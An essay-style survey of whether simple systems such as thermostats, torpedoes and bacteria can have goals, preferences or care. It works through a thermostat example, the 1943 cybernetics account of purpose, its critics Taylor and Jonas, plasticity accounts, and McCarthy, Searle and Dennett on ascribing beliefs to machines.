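# Whether simple systems can care: preference, representation and minimal agency

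## What is being asked when we ask whether a thermostat cares?

Minimal agency is the least a system needs in order to act, rather than just have events happen in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* holds that ants building a nest act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. Philosophers and biologists disagree about where that difference begins, and about whether a very simple system could want something, prefer one outcome to another, or care how things turn out. The stock example is the household thermostat, which responds differently to a cold room and a warm one. Some writers think that response involves a very small amount of wanting, and others think it involves none.

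### One thermostat, one night

Take a thermostat with its dial at 20 °C. It switches the heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when the room reaches 20.5 °C. Anywhere between those two temperatures it leaves the heater as it was. *Relay Control*, an online engineering text, gives the general rule for such devices, with a tolerance $d$ on either side of the dial setting. With $d = 0.5$ it becomes

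$$U_k = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } T_k \le 19.5 \\ \text{off} & \text{if } T_k \ge 20.5 \\ U_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T_k$ is the temperature at the $k$-th reading and $U_k$ is the state of the heater after it. A tolerance of half a degree Celsius is normal for a home. With no tolerance at all the heater would flick on and off around 20 °C, and the switch, as *Operation of the Control Loop* points out, would be sure to wear out.

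Now some invented round figures. On this night the room loses 1 °C an hour with the window shut and 5 °C an hour with it open, and the heater adds 3 °C an hour while it runs. (A real room loses heat more slowly as it gets closer to the outdoor temperature. Constant rates keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Time | Room | Heater | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 20.5 °C | goes off | |
| 23:00 | 19.5 °C | goes on | |
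| 23:30 | 20.5 °C | goes off | |
| 00:30 | 19.5 °C | goes on | |
| 01:00 | 20.5 °C | goes off | |
| 01:30 | 20.0 °C | stays off | someone opens the window |
| 01:36 | 19.5 °C | goes on | |
| 02:36 | 17.5 °C | stays on | someone shuts the window |
| 04:06 | 20.5 °C | goes off | |

Until half past one, the heater follows a ninety-minute cycle, off for an hour and on for half an hour. After that, the room loses heat through the open window faster than the heater can supply it, so it keeps cooling by 2 °C an hour with the heater running.

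The device senses only the temperature at its spot on the wall, compares it with two fixed numbers, and opens or closes a circuit. It also has a little memory. At 20.0 °C the heater is off if the room is cooling and on if it is warming, so the current temperature alone does not determine the output. Nothing in the device registers the window. By 02:36 a person in that bedroom would have got up, but the thermostat, with the room 2.5 °C below the dial setting, is in the same state as at 23:00, when the room was half a degree below it.

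Three terms describe this behavior, and hardly anyone objects to applying them to a thermostat. A *differential response* is doing one thing in one condition and another thing in a different condition. Even iron does this, since it rusts in damp air and not in dry air. The philosopher Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, finds such reliable dispositions in artifacts and in a parrot that can tell red things from others, then asks what a genuine observer of red things has that the parrot lacks. Unlike rusting iron, a thermostat has a *set point*, the reference state that a feedback controller works toward, here 20 °C. It works by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the reference state drives a change that shrinks the gap. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper of cybernetics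 (the study of control in machines and animals), contrasted this with positive feedback, which adds to the input signal and corrects nothing.

### Four questions in one

The pseudonymous blogger jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, asks whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter, since this goes against the thermostat's preference. The question is a good one partly because it gets so quickly from a set point to a preference, and then to a possible wrong done to the thermostat. "Does it care?" takes the same steps even more briefly, and it combines four separate questions.

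**Does the thermostat have a goal?** *Goal-directed behaviour* tends to reach or keep a particular result across varied starting points and disturbances. The room's return from 17.5 °C to 20.5 °C after the window was opened is evidence of such behaviour. However, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take four conditions for agency from earlier work (a boundary, being the source of one's own action, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs) and argue that each depends on a prior choice by whoever applies it. One can draw the boundary around the box on the wall, or around the box and the heater together. They note that one could credit even a broken thermostat, whose output never varies, with the goal of producing that output. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*,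 object that this line of thought makes agency a fact about the observer's perspective.

Even if a thermostat has a goal, it need not have a psychology. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a target-seeking torpedo as intrinsically purposeful, but their method considers only an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately leaves out its inner organisation. We therefore cannot infer from the torpedo's purpose, in their sense, whether it is in any mental state.

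**Does it have a psychological state, such as a preference?** A *preference* is a ranking of one option or outcome over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as an agent's subjective comparative evaluation. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining it by choice alone, without the mental state, and the dispute over whether a preference is a pattern in choices or an inner state has never been fully settled. The distinction matters for the thermostat because its switching follows a pattern that favours 20 °C over 17 °C, but it has no separate setting for 17 °C to compare with the one for 20 °C.

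Many philosophers would add that a preference needs a *representation*, an inner state that stands for some condition and can be wrong about it. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1983) quotes instructions for an electric blanket, according to which a control left on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot. Is the control mistaken about the room, or is it only responding to the heat around it?

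A preference need not involve anything that matters to the one who has it. According to the encyclopedia, the agent with the preference may be a collective. A hiring committee, for example, can rank one candidate above another and act on the ranking. Its members may care a good deal about the outcome, but it does not follow that the committee itself experiences the outcome in any way.

The word "care" has two senses here. In the weak sense, *minimal caring*, a system cares about a result if it reliably responds so as to produce or keep it. A working thermostat cares about 20 °C in this sense, more or less by stipulation. *Caring* in the demanding sense requires that something matter to the one who cares. Much of the apparent disagreement about thermostats comes from people using one word for both senses.

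Three more terms help explain what "matter to" might mean. A system has its *own stake* if success or failure makes things better or worse for the system itself, not only for its user or an observer. A bedroom at 17.5 °C is worse for the sleeper than one at 20 °C, but the thermostat works equally well at both temperatures. *Valence* is the positive or negative character of a state, and felt valence is pleasantness or unpleasantness. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system may have its own stake without being sentient, since a toxin is bad for a bacterium whether or not the bacterium feels anything.

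The fact that things matter to a being also doesn't settle whether that being matters morally. Suppose that a kick hurts a dog, so that something matters to the dog. Kant held that we may use beings without rational autonomy as mere means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, he opposed cruelty to animals because people who practise it may come to mistreat humans. Even if Kant was badly wrong about dogs, his position is not contradictory.

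**Does it matter morally?** To have *moral standing*, or moral status, is to count morally for one's own sake. Shutting the window in January to save fuel is for the sake of whoever pays the bill, not the thermostat. A Cambridge University Press chapter on *moral status* ties standing to interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the individual, and explains on that basis why paintings and cars have none. Other writers raise the question for species, ecosystems and even mountains, which suggests that one might answer yes here after answering no to every earlier question.

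jackmastermind thinks that calling the thermostat too simple to care leaves a gap in the argument, and that seems right. Complexity itself can hardly be what counts, or an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine (a contraption that does a trivial job by a long chain of steps) would have a better claim to our concern than a plain one. So "too simple" must mean that the thermostat lacks some particular property that only complex things have. Anyone who gives this reply has to name the property and explain why it is the one that matters. It is not enough that all the uncontroversial cases have it. Helmut, in the post's example, makes this mistake when he grows up among blue-eyed people and concludes that a brown-eyed stranger's welfare does not count.

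### The cases that recur

Beyond the thermostat and the torpedo, the debate returns to a few organisms. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, has no nervous system and swims toward nutrients by comparing the concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons in its most common form. The rat has a mammalian brain, and researchers have studied its choices and pleasures for decades. Humans are the one case in which nobody seriously doubts that caring in the demanding sense occurs, though people disagree about which human feature is responsible. This order is convenient, but it is easy to mistake for a scale of how much each organism cares.

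### The low bar and the high bar

A criterion that requires only negative feedback admits the thermostat, along with the float valve in a toilet cistern. A criterion *overgenerates* when it admits cases that almost everyone wants excluded. Some people accept the result. Kagan and colleagues report that certain accounts of agency, based on what a system can do, would admit at least sufficiently complex thermostats. They reply that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, since it merely reacts.

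They themselves propose that an agent's rules for transforming information must change as a result of its past activity. No ordinary thermostat qualifies, though the paper is inconsistent about which lower class it belongs to. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" among the memoryless systems but puts "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same device, a class higher. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead excludes the thermostat because it compares the temperature with its set point but never appraises the significance of the result. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets a still stricter requirement, reserving the word "agency" for the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the best.

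This stricter requirement excludes thermostats, but it also risks excluding animals and infants. In the philosophy of action, the standard theory says, roughly, that an agent acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says this seems "clearly too demanding" for simpler organisms. Donald Davidson, whose work is the basis of the theory, thought that having such attitudes requires language. Taken strictly, his view excludes rats, and it seems to exclude six-month-old babies too. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes the problem to starting with human intentional action, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms.

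The same dilemma arises in ethics, where more is at stake. If full moral status requires sophisticated capacities such as autonomy, infants lack it. If sentience is enough, infants have full moral status, but so do most animals. Common opinion resists giving animals the same status as adult humans, though some philosophers, including Tom Regan, welcome it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of these theories suggests that none fully succeeds in including all infants and cognitively impaired humans while excluding most animals. Requiring sentience does at least exclude thermostats, on the usual assumption that they feel nothing. A theory that based moral status on goals or preferences alone would need another way to exclude them.

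One response is that there may be several kinds of agency, with no single threshold for all of them. A low threshold for having a goal is harmless as long as nobody infers moral standing from it. Kagan and colleagues would describe two systems with the same informational properties in the same words, whatever the systems are made of, but they explicitly deny that this makes the systems morally equivalent.

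Another response is to look for a standard of agency that bacteria meet and thermostats don't. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-workers proposed one in 2009, on which an agent must regulate its own interactions with its surroundings and maintain itself by metabolism. This includes bacteria but excludes present-day machines. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws a similar line based on where the goal comes from, since a designer assigns a machine's goal, while a living organisation generates its own most basic goal, which is to go on existing. (The paper does not count even this as agency in the strong sense.) Such a standard sorts the cases much as most people already do, which is some evidence for it. But Helmut's test also sorted his cases well until the stranger arrived, so a defender of metabolism still has to explain why metabolism should make the difference.

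## Is steering toward a goal enough to have a purpose?

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that steering toward a goal was enough, at least for the kind of purpose a scientist needs to talk about. Their paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. But it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, a view on which something can have a purpose without being alive.

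### The classification of 1943

The paper first defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. An output is a change the entity produces in its surroundings, and an input is an outside event that changes the entity. The paper then divides behaviour into two classes, divides the first of those in two, and continues this way for four divisions in all.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
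|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it. |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo is purposeful, and a roulette wheel is not. |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | The torpedo corrects its course as it runs. A snake strikes too fast for any correction. |
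| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object heads for where the goal is going to be | A cat runs toward the mouse's future position. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. |

Predictions can be ranked by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates them from humans.

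"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "teleology" only for purpose controlled by feedback. The paper argues that the word had fallen into disrepute because people took it to mean a cause that comes later than its effect. A torpedo that steers by sound needs no such cause, since it responds to the sound that is reaching it now.

How the thermostat is classified in this scheme depends on what we count as part of it. If we include a boiler and its tank of oil, the whole system is active, purposeful, feedback-controlled and non-predictive. But the box on the wall, taken alone, only controls energy that stays outside it, as the soaring bird does. On a strict reading, it is passive and so cannot be purposeful.

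*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, yet it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on the history of these ideas, reconciles the two claims by supposing that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act but continues to guide only some of them. This fits the paper's example of a snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not its example of a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light. It is hard to see how that machine differs from an aimed gun, which the paper says has no purpose of its own.

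They exclude the gun because it can be fired at random as easily as at a target, so reaching a target is no part of how it works. A clock does not qualify because its movement is not directed toward any specific final condition, even though somebody designed it with a purpose and it runs in good order. The torpedo passes because target-seeking is built into its operation. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (on the philosophical content of the cybernetic concept of an "internal goal"), explains that a hunting rifle works the same way whether or not there is an animal in front of it, whereas the appearance of a target changes everything the torpedo does.

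However, the word "purposeful" means less than this suggests. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and concedes that this definition is vague and even "operationally largely meaningless". It keeps the concept because of the human case. When we decide to drink a glass of water, we select the purpose, not the muscle contractions, and the paper calls that purpose a physiological fact rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may well be true of the drinker, but a method that examines only inputs and outputs could not reveal such a fact about the torpedo.

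The best evidence in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" that bodies and machines have something in common comes from patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. A machine can miss a moving target in much the same way. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and swings wider each time. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity is a good reason to think that human action uses feedback, but it doesn't show that everything that uses feedback is acting.

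### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless boulder behaves when leaves blow past it. A goal is supposed to be a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else, but "correlation" is never defined. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, so a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence would have reached a goal.

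Better wording might answer those two complaints, but a third is more fundamental. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a ship, but it also makes a noise and uses up its fuel. Perhaps we call only hitting the ship its goal because we know what navies want torpedoes for.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, published the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Rózsahegyi reports that they answered the third point by saying that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, that of a light-seeking machine is the light, and that of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. They also allowed for negative goals, as when a machine avoids the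 light.

They also asked their readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. In their reply, as quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, they asked what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a human being drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. Someone who sees only the car's path has the same evidence in both cases.

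But the same evidence can come from different things, just as a forged banknote can look like a real one. Taylor pointed out that agents do not have to watch their own behaviour to learn what their purposes are. The driver already knows that he is trying to kill the man before the car moves. In Taylor's account, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. He used both words very broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him may be said to have believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. If "belief" is that broad, it is less obvious why the torpedo should not have one.

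The reply also changed the classification. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener now accepted that purposeful behaviour could be passive, giving a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This lets the box on the wall count as purposeful, but it also makes the category much broader, because a compass needle merely swings until it comes to rest, as a great many things do.

Israel Scheffler, a later critic whom Rózsahegyi discusses, pointed out another difficulty. The goal is supposed to be the final state, and signals from the goal are supposed to guide the object toward it. But the final state is in the future, so it cannot send signals. The goal must then be the ship, which exists throughout, rather than the hit. Rózsahegyi replies that the goal cannot be the ship alone, because a light-seeking machine and a light-avoiding one may respond to the same lamp. The machines differ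 in the relation to the lamp that each tends to reach, and their internal structure determines that relation.

A designer with a result in mind gave them that structure, and she concludes that nobody can explain an automaton's goal without referring to human goals. This is plainly right as an account of where automata come from. But an identical torpedo that came together by accident in a scrapyard would chase ships just as well, and one could find out what it was chasing without knowing its origin.

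### Jonas on the torpedo

The philosopher Hans Jonas published a more thorough attack, *A Critique of Cybernetics*, in 1953. It contains at least five arguments, which vary greatly in strength.

The easiest target was the 1943 paper's definition of a goal as a final condition. Every organism ends up dead, and a dead organism stands in a definite relation to its surroundings, so the definition makes death the goal of life. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does less harm to the account as a whole, because feedback provides a test that death fails. A torpedo knocked off course by a wave turns back toward the ship, but an animal saved from starving does not turn back toward starvation. The fault lies in the word "final", since even a thermostat has no final condition. Its heater keeps cycling until somebody switches it off. A thermostat does have a condition that it keeps returning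 to, and a defender of the paper would do better to define goals that way.

Jonas also considered the torpedo part by part. Sound upsets an electrical balance in the receiver, and a current flows until the balance is restored, turning the rudder. Because each part only evens out an imbalance next to it and none interacts directly with the ship, Jonas saw no reason to credit the whole torpedo with seeking the ship. But the same reasoning would rule out purpose in a person reaching for a glass of water. Each neuron in the person's brain lets charged atoms flow across its membrane according to the local voltage and concentrations, and none interacts directly with the glass. Jonas could reply that we know from our own case that people have purposes, whatever their neurons are doing, and that we have no such knowledge of torpedoes. This is reasonable, but it relies on self-knowledge and abandons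 the argument from parts.

If a man inside the torpedo steers it toward the ship, the purpose is his and does not extend to the hull and the propeller, which he merely uses. The man could be replaced with a relay that turns the rudder as he would have turned it. According to Jonas, removing the one part that had a purpose cannot give that purpose to the rest of the machine.

The murderous car is the same thought experiment as Jonas's. Rosenblueth and Wiener replace the driver with a mechanism, observe that the car's path is unchanged, and infer that the purpose remains, whereas Jonas replaces the pilot with a mechanism and infers that the purpose is gone. Both sides assume an answer to the disputed question of whether a device that takes over the steering also takes over the purpose. So Jonas does beg the question against anyone who thinks that having the purpose just consists in steering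 that way.

Part of his argument still holds. Two pilots may steer identically, one to sink the ship and the other to earn his pay, and the second may be content if the warhead fails to explode. Their purposes differ even though their steering is the same, so a pilot's purposes must involve more than steering. A cybernetician can answer that both pilots at least have the purpose of reaching the ship, and that the relay takes over only this purpose.

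A simple torpedo that misses its target keeps going until it runs out of fuel. Jonas thought such a machine was as "satisfied" as one that hits, because its mechanism has done all it ever does. This is a weak argument against machines in general, because an engineer can add a component that registers the miss and sends the torpedo round again. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama include this kind of response to the outcome in their minimum conditions for genuine teleological behaviour. A system must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to disturbances, and bring it to a meaningful end by acknowledging success and moving on, persisting, or giving up coherently.

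Even the thermostat registers failure a little. At 02:36 on the night with the open window, its heater was still running because the room was still too cold. But registering a failure is different from being worse off for it. Jonas traced purpose to the needs of a metabolising organism, so he surely had being worse off in mind.

Jonas's most durable point is that serving a purpose differs from having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they deny that clocks and guns are purposeful, so they and Jonas disagree only about whether a torpedo has a purpose or merely serves one. People built the torpedo for a purpose, but that does not settle the question. A sheepdog serves the farmer's purposes, and generations of breeders made it good at doing so, but it also has purposes of its own.

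A miswired torpedo supports Jonas's case better. If a technician reverses two leads, the torpedo turns away from every ship it detects. Judged by its behaviour, it is now excellent at avoiding ships, and Rosenblueth and Wiener allow negative goals such as avoidance. The navy would call it broken, but nothing in its inputs and outputs justifies that word, because the purpose it fails to achieve is the navy's.

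According to Nahas, Jonas and two French critics of cybernetics, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon, all complain that cybernetics left out the agent. An artifact gets its purpose from a maker or user who already has purposes, so not every purpose can come from someone else. This seems right. Nahas concludes that an account of purpose without an agent either eliminates purpose or fails to explain it. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have explained what it is for a purpose to belong to someone, but it doesn't challenge the more modest claim that the torpedo's behaviour is goal-directed.

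### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Other philosophers pursued the modest claim but dropped the requirement that the goal send signals. That requirement causes problems even with animals. A dog may dig for a bone that another dog has already taken, even though the missing bone sends no signals.

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1947 that the mark of goal-directedness is *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same goal under a variety of circumstances. He worked the idea out in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Let a system start in state $s$, and let $f$ stand for the conditions that it meets. The conditions under which it reaches the goal $G$ form a set, which Braithwaite called the variancy:

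$$V_G(s) = \{\, f : \text{from } s, \text{ under conditions } f, \text{ the system reaches } G \,\}$$

Behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member, and a larger set makes it more plastic. For the bedroom at 17.5 °C, with a heater that adds 3 °C an hour, the set contains every constant rate of heat loss below 3 °C an hour. The room loses 1 °C an hour with the window shut, so it recovers, but it loses 5 °C an hour with the window open, which is outside the set.

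Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and again in lectures of 1977, developed a related account that came to pair plasticity with *persistence*. A system is persistent if it keeps to its goal because changes in it compensate for disturbances. Neither property involves a cause in the future, and neither requires a mind. (Plasticity does not require a mechanistic outlook either. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses Braithwaite's concept to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would deny exists.)

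Now let go of a marble on the inside of a bowl. Wherever it starts, it rolls about and settles at the bottom, and if you push it, it comes back. It reaches one result from many starting points and recovers from disturbances, yet almost nobody wants to say that it has the goal of reaching the bottom. The criterion overgenerates, and the resemblance to a controller is more than superficial. If thick oil fills the bowl, then near the bottom the marble's distance $x$ from its resting point shrinks at a rate proportional to that distance,

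$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx$$

where $k$ is a constant. A heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the room and the set point closes the gap according to the same equation, if we ignore heat loss. Given only the two curves, nobody could tell which was the marble.

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables involved be independent of one another. The laws of physics allow any combination of the rate at which a room loses heat and the rate at which a heater supplies it. If the wire to the heater is cut, for example, the heater will sit idle in a freezing room. The thermostat compensates for heat loss by matching the two rates. The marble in the bowl fails Nagel's requirement because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back.

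Nagel's condition separates the marble from the thermostat only if we treat the thermostat's wire as removable and the bowl's shape as fixed. If we flattened the bowl, no force would push a marble ten centimetres from the centre back toward it. And as long as the wire is in place, physics ties the heater to the temperature about as firmly as it ties the force on the marble to the slope. So whether a system meets the condition seems to depend on which parts we have already decided to hold fixed.

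The 1943 classification could also exclude the marble as passive, since whoever lifted it to the side of the bowl supplied the energy for its descent, whereas a thermostat uses a weak signal to release energy from a separate store. That is a real physical difference, but Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer use it to exclude the marble once they counted the compass as purposeful. Requiring purposeful things to be active would also have excluded the soaring bird, which the classification counted as passive, and a vulture that glides down to a carcass is surely after something.

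Another test is to put an obstacle in the system's way. William James observed in 1890 that iron filings stay pressed against a card held between them and a magnet, whereas Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, soon finds a way round or over it. A marble behind a ridge stays there. The thermostat does little better, because when a window is open it can only run the heater. By this standard, it is much closer to the marble than to a rat that takes a new route when the old one is blocked.

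In the *Intentions* section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky makes a similar comparison with Builder, an imagined process that stacks blocks. Builder rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, so it seems to want a tower there. Once we know that it only finds blocks and puts them on other blocks, it looks much like a ball rolling downhill. Minsky counts persistence as just one ingredient of having a goal. His comparison should also make us careful about denying that something has a goal because we can explain how it works. Someone may one day explain the rat as completely as Builder, and that would hardly show that the rat had never been trying to get anywhere.

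These tests all concern what a system would do as well as what it does. A torpedo on its way to a stationary ship in calm water may never need to correct its course. We call it goal-directed because it would have turned if the ship had moved. In *The property of goal‐directedness*, Tugby argues that it is difficult to state such conditions without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. If any sharp turn would burn out the torpedo's guidance, it would not have followed a ship that turned sharply, even though it is homing on the ship now. We could say that it would have followed if nothing had interfered with the pursuit of its goal, but that definition would be circular because it uses the word "goal".

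Taylor's question about which result is the goal also arises here. A thermostat that keeps a bedroom near 20 °C also persistently and plastically keeps the sleeper comfortable and the pipes from freezing. An experiment can separate these results. If someone holds a warm lamp close to the thermostat, its sensor stays warm and the heater stays off, while the room, the pipes and the sleeper get cold. So one can find a goal in the thermostat's behaviour without consulting the designer, as Rosenblueth and Wiener maintained, but that goal is keeping its own sensor warm, which is not why people buy thermostats.

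## Does a system want something whenever it helps to describe it that way?

If a lamp heats a thermostat and leaves the bedroom cold, someone might say that the thermostat thinks the room is hot and doesn't want it any hotter. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that such a description can be correct as well as convenient. Much of the debate that followed is about belief, but it bears on wanting too, because wants explain behaviour only together with beliefs. Wanting a warm room leads a person to light the stove only if she believes the stove will warm it.

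### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of mental states to machines. An ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. Legitimacy is easiest to judge for something like a thermostat, since we know how it works, but ascriptions are most useful when we know very little about the workings, as with a large computer system that other people wrote.

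McCarthy's thermostat has a tolerance of one degree. He ascribed three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, "The room should be ok". In his description, the thermostat sends a message to the furnace when it believes that the room is too cold or too hot, and leaves the heat as it is when it believes that the room is OK. He ascribed nothing more to it, so it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the words used to state its beliefs belong to our language.

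To stop people from ascribing whatever beliefs they like, he proposed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly as information comes in. The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain its behaviour, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. A car gets none or hardly any, although it is more complex than a thermostat.

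McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is of "modest intellectual benefit" and that he was partly trying to provoke. But it has some benefit, because the same three beliefs describe a thermostat whether it measures temperature with a bent metal strip or a microchip. The vocabulary can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from turning off the hot water.

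The philosopher John Searle thought that this emptied the word "belief" of meaning. (He liked to tell how he had asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed and got the three beliefs in reply, a story reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).) Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from facts like "humans have beliefs and thermostats don't", and that any theory that denies them is false. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, he argued, so do most of the other machines in the room, and a science of the mind can no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats or livers. He took our ordinary talk about what machines "know" to be metaphor. Tools extend our purposes, so we find it natural to attribute our states of mind to them.

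Searle admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but he listed what a real belief would require. It would need content, conditions under which it was true, and a direction of fit, meaning that a belief has to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. It would also have to be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. This last requirement is too strict, because a rat may well expect food behind a door, even though it is hard to imagine the rat being dogmatic about it.

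McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that telephones and light switches believe nothing. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, as it sometimes is with thermostats. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will know what the furnace is going to do. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system should still include both numbers.

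This answers the charge that mind would be everywhere, but it does less to show that "belief" keeps its meaning. A neighbour who believes her room is too cold may put on a jumper, shut the window or complain to the landlord, but if the thermostat believes it, we can expect only that a circuit will close. We therefore learn much less from ascribing the belief to the thermostat than to the neighbour, and by McCarthy's own definition the ascription to the thermostat looks useful but not quite legitimate. His reply also refers to what "someone" knows. An engineer can express everything she knows about a thermostat without mentioning belief, which leaves unclear whether the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer.

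### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we base the prediction on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if the clock has been filled with liquid helium.

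In the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This is how most of us would predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. His earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) had described a system whose behaviour we can explain and predict this way "at least sometimes". The later wording is stricter, which matters because the strategy works a little on almost anything. For example, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but that one can trick it into taking the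 second-best path.

Dennett argues that the strategy gives us no new power to predict what a lectern will do. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew this and chose the belief and the desire to match. This objection doesn't apply to a thermostat, since somebody who knows nothing about switches can predict what it will do by considering what it wants.

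Dennett allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, though he called it as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. But a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Strictly, we can say only that it believes that some $A$ is too $F$ or too $G$, and that it should do $K$ if it wants the $A$ to be more $F$. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so nothing in the mechanism itself makes its states about warmth.

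Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more ways to find out about the temperature, including an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He added some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it more tasks: choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checking the weather stripping.

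Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. A device that buys fuel and checks for shivering people would be useless on a water tank. Eventually we can't imagine it working in any other setting, and then, according to Dennett, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. The device also becomes more sensitive to its surroundings. If we move it, its sensors detect the change and put it into a state that suits the new place, whereas the plain thermostat would carry on as before if connected to a tank.

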